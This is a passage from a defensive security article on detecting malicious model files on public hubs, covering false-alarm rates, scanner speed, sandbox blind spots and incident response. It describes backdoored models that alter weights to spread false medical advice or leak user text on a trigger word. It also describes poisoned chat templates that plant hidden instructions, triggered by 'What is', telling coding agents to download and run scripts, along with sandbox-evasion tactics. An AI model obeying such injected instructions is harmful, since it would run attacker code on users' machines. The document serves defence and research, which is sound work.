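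Random samples are poorly suited to measuring recall because malicious models are so rare. At the rate found in ModelShield's first scan, a researcher would have to inspect about 2,600 models on average to find one, and a reliable estimate of recall would take dozens.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Because attacks are rare, a seemingly low false-positive rate can also make most alerts false. Suppose a detector scans the 105,000 Hugging Face models, catches all 41 malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 104,959. It produces about 1,050 false alarms, so only 41 of its roughly 1,091 alerts, or about 1 in 27, are real.

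The general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of models that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. When π is very small, f must be even smaller, or false alarms will outnumber real ones. The next table applies some measured rates to the same 105,000 models, assuming each detector catches all 41 malicious ones.

| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
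|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | DynaHug, text generation | 52 | 44% |
| 0.56% | ModelTracer, hub scan | 583 | 7% |
| 1% | Example above | 1,050 | 4% |
| 1.4% | DynaHug, text classification | 1,466 | 3% |
| 6.3% | ModelScan or PickleScan, PickleBall set | 6,664 | 0.6% |

These are rough projections. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a quarter of the harmless files in the PickleBall set are YOLO models, which are much less common on the hub. Many newer models also have no pickle file. Even so, the actual check of 10,000 models had similar results. The static scanners together produced 557 false alarms and eight correct alerts, so 1.4% of the alerts were correct.

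Analysts have to investigate each alert, and Digregorio and colleagues needed at least ten minutes to check an unfamiliar action. At ten minutes each, 1,050 false alarms would take 175 hours. On a busy hub, analysts would soon start to skip alerts and could easily miss the 41 real ones.

ModelShield's zero false positives could matter more in practice than PickleScan's higher F1 score. One file in four in the PickleBall set is malicious, so missed attacks lower F1 a lot and false positives lower it only a little. Malicious files are much rarer on a hub.

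Even with zero errors in 252 harmless files, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is p, the chance that a detector passes all 252 files is (1 − p)²⁵², which is 5% when p is about 1.2%. At that rate, ModelShield would produce about 1,240 false alarms among the 105,000 models.

RE-MOAT's hub scan produced no false positives among roughly 77,950 harmless files, so the same calculation gives a much lower limit of about 0.004%, or four false alarms in 105,000 models. The true limit is somewhat higher because many of the files came from the same repositories and probably behave alike. The scan also left out files that needed extra packages, which are a common source of unexpected activity.

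### Speed

Ali and Case timed six tools on the models from their hub scan. The figures are in seconds per model and leave out the time for downloading:

| Tool | Median | Mean | 90% finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| PickleScan | 0.07 | 3.26 | 4.08 |
| ModelScan | 2.33 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| ModelAudit | 2.45 | 5.60 | 11.05 |
| DynaHug | 3.54 | 9.55 | 19.98 |
| ModelShield | 12.34 | 17.79 | 35.47 |

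ModelShield is the slowest because it loads each model and then runs it on an input. Matching the recorded events against its patterns takes only a quarter of a second on average. DynaHug is faster partly because it stops after loading.

At a mean of 17.79 seconds per model, one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day. Using the median time would overestimate this at about 7,000, because slow models take up a large share of the day. One copy would need about 22 days to process 105,000 models. The models in the first Hugging Face scan had been uploaded over six weeks, so a single copy could have kept up with them.

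Checking a hub's older models would take more machines. Hugging Face has about 3.27 million public model repositories, which would take one copy of ModelShield about 22 months to check, or 50 copies about two weeks. These estimates exclude the time to download models and restore a clean sandbox after each run. They also exclude files over ModelShield's 5 GB limit, which would need larger machines.

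A hub could save time by running static scanners first and sending only the flagged models to the sandbox. In the check of 10,000 models, ModelShield would have run only 565, taking under three hours instead of about two days. It would also have cleared most of the 557 false alarms. But a model that gets past the static scanners would never reach the sandbox, as would have happened with the five compressed joblib files.

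## Payloads that a sandbox run does not reveal

Even a malicious model that reaches the sandbox can leave a clean trace. ModelShield's 37 misses in the PickleBall set show some of the reasons, and attacks from 2026 show others. The table groups these cases by cause, because each cause needs a different response.

| Why the run misses the payload | Example | Best response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
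| The payload does not run | It needs a package that the sandbox lacks | Varied environments, longer runs, decoy data | More machines and more time per model |
| It runs after loading | A function in the file acts when somebody uses the model | Test inference too | A suitable input for each type of model |
| It needs no shell | Python code reads a key and sends it away | Record files and connections | Larger traces and more false alarms |
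| Someone else does the harm | The model prints a command and the user runs it | Inspect the chat template and any extra data in the file | A separate tool, and time to read unusual templates |

### Payloads that do not run

The simplest case is a missing package, which the defender can install before a second run. Version conflicts are harder to notice. Digregorio and colleagues point out that a model file may work only with a particular version of its framework or of Python. They suggest keeping several environments and choosing one based on the model's configuration or the errors from a first run. Running every model in every environment would avoid this choice, but at ModelShield's average of 17.8 seconds per run, five environments would take about a minute and a half per model.

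A crash warrants closer inspection than an ordinary loading error. Ali and Case warn that a malformed file can exploit a flaw in the framework's file-reading code and crash the process before anything recognisable appears in the trace. Most crashes probably come from damaged or incompatible files, but the trace alone may not be enough to distinguish them from an attack.

Payloads for Windows normally fail on Linux, where both RE-MOAT and ModelShield run. A defender could add a Windows sandbox and record new processes with Sysmon, Microsoft's monitoring tool, but would then need a second set of rules for normal behavior. A static scan takes less work. The four Windows payloads that ModelShield missed call a Windows-only Python module or start the Windows calculator, and a scanner can look for both names on any operating system. Python's error message may include the missing module's name,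 so error messages are worth saving with the trace.

Some malware checks its surroundings and stays idle if it seems to be under observation. In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file in the wild that did this. None seems to have been reported since, although a file that evaded analysis would be less likely to be reported.

The closest known case is Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the Hugging Face repository whose victims had to run a script themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the script fetched a command from a public website and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. This step failed on Linux, and the script hid the error. On Windows, the command led to the download of a program that stole passwords. The program checked for debuggers, virtual machines and unusually little memory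 or disk space, and tried to switch off some of Windows' security monitoring. These sandbox checks were in the downloaded program, not in a model file. But the attackers were already using a model hub, so a model's payload could easily include the same checks.

One response is to make the sandbox resemble an ordinary computer, with a normal amount of memory and disk space. Fewer sandboxes then fit on one machine.

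Longer runs can catch payloads that wait before acting. The Windows malware paused for up to 60 seconds before starting its final program. Adding a minute to every ModelShield run would cut its capacity from about 4,856 models a day to about 1,110, and an attacker could still choose a longer delay. A defender can also set the sandbox's clock forward to trigger a payload that waits for a certain date, but encrypted connections may then fail because their certificates appear to have expired.

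A payload that waits for a particular input is harder to counter. Suppose a payload in a language model acts only when the model receives three particular tokens (the pieces of text it processes) in a row. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a random three-token input has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of matching, so testing more random inputs will not solve the problem. A static scanner has a better chance of finding the payload, because the code that starts the shell may be in the file even if the trigger never appears.

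A payload may also run but find nothing to steal. ThreatRoundup reports that the second model in the ARTEX campaign, which contained code but no weights, looked for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one specific model-serving platform. A general-purpose sandbox would record little more than failed searches. A defender who protects a particular system can copy its folder layout into the sandbox and fill it with decoy data, but must update the decoys as the real system changes and make sure they never contain a working password.

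### Payloads that run after loading

The 19 models that Ali and Case assigned to the inference phase, out of 41, covered six formats:

| Format | Acted during loading | Acted during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 12 | 7 |
| PyTorch | 5 | 4 |
| Joblib | 4 | 3 |
| NumPy | 1 | 3 |
| Dill | 0 | 1 |
| Scikit-learn | 0 | 1 |

The fake Qwen2 model is in the wrong column, because its shell started during loading. The scikit-learn model that ran `touch` may also be in the wrong column, because Ali and Case describe its payload as part of the step in which pickle rebuilds an object, which normally happens during loading.

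The remaining 17 are not independent examples either. Six came from one account, which seems to have uploaded much the same demonstration in different formats. Another account contributed nine of the 22 loading-phase models. The table is good evidence that inference-phase payloads exist on Hugging Face in several formats, but the proportion could be quite different in another six weeks.

These corrections also affect the comparison with DynaHug, which monitors only loading. Ali and Case calculate that DynaHug could cover at most five of the nine PyTorch models, because the other four act during inference. They count the fake Qwen2 model among those four, so the correct number is probably six.

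Some of the inference-phase files return a function instead of a model, so a sandbox script has to use whatever the loader returns. It should also call the same functions as the real application, since a model may have one function for generating text and another for processing a single input, with a payload in only one of them.

Attacks on framework flaws can also take effect only after loading. Digregorio and colleagues used known flaws to test RE-MOAT. Those in Keras took effect during loading, but their attack on the PyTorch flaw, CVE-2025-32434, took effect only when the model processed an input. A test that only loaded that file could have ended normally even on a vulnerable version of PyTorch.

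Many users download a model to train it further on their own data, and this can run code that neither loading nor inference uses. A sandbox run that covers only those two phases would also miss a payload in that code. Digregorio and colleagues count training as a separate phase, but RE-MOAT has no allowlist for it, and ModelShield does not cover it either. Users can add one short training step with made-up data to the sandbox run, but this needs more memory than inference, and they would first have to find out what harmless models do during training.

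### Payloads that need no shell

Recording file and network activity reveals many payloads that act inside the Python process without starting a shell, because opening a file or a connection requires a system call.

A process normally has its environment variables in memory already, so Python code can read them without a system call. When the ARTEX models took keys from these variables, only the upload to Hugging Face would have left a clear record. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that add files to a repository there, which would have stopped the theft.

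Some payloads make no suspicious system calls at all. In 2024, the security company that develops Fickling demonstrated a method it named Sleepy Pickle, which attacks the model instead of the computer. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* explains that the payload runs when the victim loads the file and then alters the model in memory. It can change some of the weights, or replace the functions that handle the model's inputs and outputs. The company built three examples:

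- **False medical advice.** The payload altered GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it would claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. It used a version of Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that changes a small part of the weights to alter one piece of a model's knowledge. The extra code and data can take up less than 0.1% of the file, and the payload acted only in certain time zones.
- **Stolen text.** The payload recorded what users typed. When a secret word appeared in a later input, the model returned everything it had recorded.
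- **Malicious links.** The payload added links to the summaries that the model wrote.

Changing numbers already in memory requires no new process, file or connection. A trace of the first example might show a slightly unusual load, for instance because the payload looked up the time zone, but nothing that a detector could reasonably flag as an attack. In the second, the stolen text leaves through the application's normal answers, so watching the network would not help much either.

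Trail of Bits recommends safer formats such as SafeTensors and models from trusted organisations. It calls scanners and restricted loaders ineffective because a determined attacker can get around them. This seems too harsh on restricted loaders, since a Sleepy Pickle payload has to call a function that runs its code, and PyTorch's weights_only mode is meant to block such calls. Some of the caution is fair, though, because the mode became the default only after the article came out and has had a serious flaw.

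If a user loads a pickle file without restrictions and converts it to SafeTensors, the new file may contain weights altered by the payload, in a format that people trust. The original file still holds the unaltered weights, because the payload changes them only in memory. Loading with weights_only before converting avoids this. A defender can also compare the arrays in memory with the stored ones after an unrestricted load, although this would not reveal a replaced function.

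The same kind of change can happen in the memory of a graphics processor, which most security tools do not monitor. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a malicious Python module that rewrites a model's weights there. They work for Stealthium, which sells monitoring for graphics processors. Its product links each job on the processor to the Python code that started it, but detecting the changed weights themselves is still a research project at the company.

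### Models that get someone else to run the command

Writing on the security site Malspark in November 2026, Düzgün reported five malicious GGUF models. Their poisoned chat templates added instructions that never appeared in the chat window.

An account called Mir2k published the two models containing the hidden Windows trojan, and these models accounted for about 80% of the downloads. Every answer they gave began with a line of PowerShell that would unpack the trojan if a user copied and ran it.

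The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands on a computer. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the phrase as "What is", so an ordinary question could trigger the attack.

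Loading any of these models looks normal, and a short inference test with random numbers may not use the template. Even if the test asks the right question, the model's process only produces text, and the shell starts later in the user's terminal or in the agent. Monitoring the agent's process for unexpected shells would not help much, because coding agents routinely start shells.

The best response is to inspect the template. A defender can apply it to a few ordinary messages and compare the resulting text with the originals. Someone has to read the differences, because harmless templates also often add a standard greeting or instruction, but a PowerShell command would stand out. Düzgün's open-source tool gguf-radar scans for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

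Models in SafeTensors and PyTorch formats come with chat templates too, usually in a separate file, so they need the same check. SafeTensors models are less exposed to the hidden trojan because the SafeTensors loader rejects a file with extra data at the end.

Coding agents need their own limits. An agent that works in a sandbox or asks before running a downloaded script can do less damage when it receives a false instruction. But frequent approval requests slow the work down, and users may start approving them without reading.

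A template can also attack the software that processes it. According to ThreatRoundup, the fake Llama model in the ARTEX campaign contained a template designed to break out of the template engine and run code. The Transformers library uses a restricted engine that blocks this, but some model servers use an unrestricted one. On such a server, the code would run in the server's process, where a monitor could record any shell it started.

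In the Mir2k attack, the attacker published the models with the trojan already inside but did not rewrite the templates until November 26, so an earlier test of the templates would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded the files before that date have the trojan without the instruction to run it.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. It also reports that a model on Ollama, another model-sharing service, had the same checksum as one of the malicious files and had been downloaded 173 times. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, so files with matching checksums are almost certainly identical.

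### How the checks fit together

No single check covers all these cases, but the cheap ones can go first. For an organisation that wants to use a model from a public hub, a sensible order is:

1. **Fix the copy.** Download the whole repository at one specific revision and record the checksums of its files. Every later step should use this copy.
2. **Scan it statically.** Reject files with clearly malicious code. Check data-only files for extra data, and inspect the chat template.
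3. **Run it in the sandbox.** Do this for every file that can run code, including the repository's Python files if the application needs them. Test loading, inference and, where relevant, training.
4. **Restrict the production load.** Keep weights_only or safe mode on wherever the model allows it, and give the process only the files, keys and connections it needs.
5. **Monitor production.** Watch for new processes, unusual files and unexpected connections for as long as the model is in use.

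Step 3 should include files that the static scanner passed. An organisation that adopts ten models a day, unlike a large hub, can easily run them all, since ten runs take about three minutes at ModelShield's average speed.

Digregorio and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They expect static analysis to reject known patterns with few resources and restricted loaders to block specific dangerous mechanisms, leaving dynamic analysis to detect new attacks and misused framework functions. In the ARTEX campaign, PyTorch's default mode would have blocked the malicious pickle files regardless of a scanner's result, but not the attacker's Python files.

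Even extensive sandbox testing can miss a payload triggered by a real date, a real user's input or a particular company's server. Production monitoring is also needed because such a payload will eventually meet its trigger there. Real data is at risk by then, so the monitor should be able to stop the process as well as send an alert.

Automatic stopping can take a service offline after a false alarm. New programs are the easiest to handle because, if a model server never needs to start one after loading, the defender can block them all, and any attempt is worth investigating. For frameworks such as Keras, which may start uname while loading a model, the block should begin after loading. There are more harmless explanations for unusual files and connections, so an alert is often a better response to them.

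### Responding to an alert

After a sandbox alert, the analyst has time to investigate carefully because the payload has not reached any real data. The analyst should save the model files, the trace and the error messages, then work out what started the shell, if necessary by comparing the trace with that of a harmless model. Nobody should open the suspicious file on a workstation to see what happens.

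If the shell has no legitimate explanation, the next step is to block the model and search for other copies. Colleagues may have already downloaded it, and copies can remain in local caches after the hub removes the original. Reporting the model also helps people outside the organisation. Hugging Face removed the fake Qwen2 model within two days of Ali and Case reporting it. They also told Amazon Web Services, which hosted the attacker's server, and the company took action against the server.

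An alert in production is more urgent. Datadog advises analysts to investigate the model and the shell first, and to isolate the affected computer or container once they have confirmed the attack. If an unexplained shell appears on a server with real keys, isolating the server first seems wiser, because a payload can steal a key in seconds and the team can reconnect the server if the alarm turns out to be false. Isolating the server is better than switching it off, because an attack like Sleepy Pickle leaves its changes only in memory.

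Once the attack is confirmed, Datadog recommends returning to a known good configuration, removing the model, identifying which data the attacker accessed and scanning for similar models elsewhere. The team should also find out how the file got in, because the fix depends on whether it came from a download, a shared folder or another compromised system.

Deleting the model does not undo what its payload did. HiddenLayer advises wiping any Windows computer that ran the privacy-filter script instead of trying to clean it, and not logging in to anything from it before then. Owners should replace every password and key stored on the computer and end all browser sessions, since a stolen session can let an attacker in without a password or a second login step. On a Linux model server, the credentials to replace are more likely to include cloud tokens, SSH keys, database passwords and access tokens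 for model hubs.

### Why a clean run does not certify a model

A clean run lowers the chance that a model is malicious, but often by less than people expect. ModelShield reached 62% recall on the PickleBall set once all packages were installed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspicious files are malicious. At that recall, ModelShield would flag 62 of the 100 and pass the other 38, along with the 900 harmless files. A file that passes would still have a 38 in 938 chance of being malicious, or about 1 in 25, compared with 1 in 10 before the run.

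The example is pessimistic because many of the payloads that ModelShield missed did nothing worse than print a message. But it is also optimistic, because an attacker can test a file against ModelShield's public code before uploading it, and most of the files in the PickleBall set date from before ModelShield existed.

The result also applies only to the files and conditions of that run. A useful record includes the checksums, software versions, phases tested, length of the run and a verdict such as "no unexpected behaviour observed". If the repository changes, even just its chat template, the new version needs its own test.
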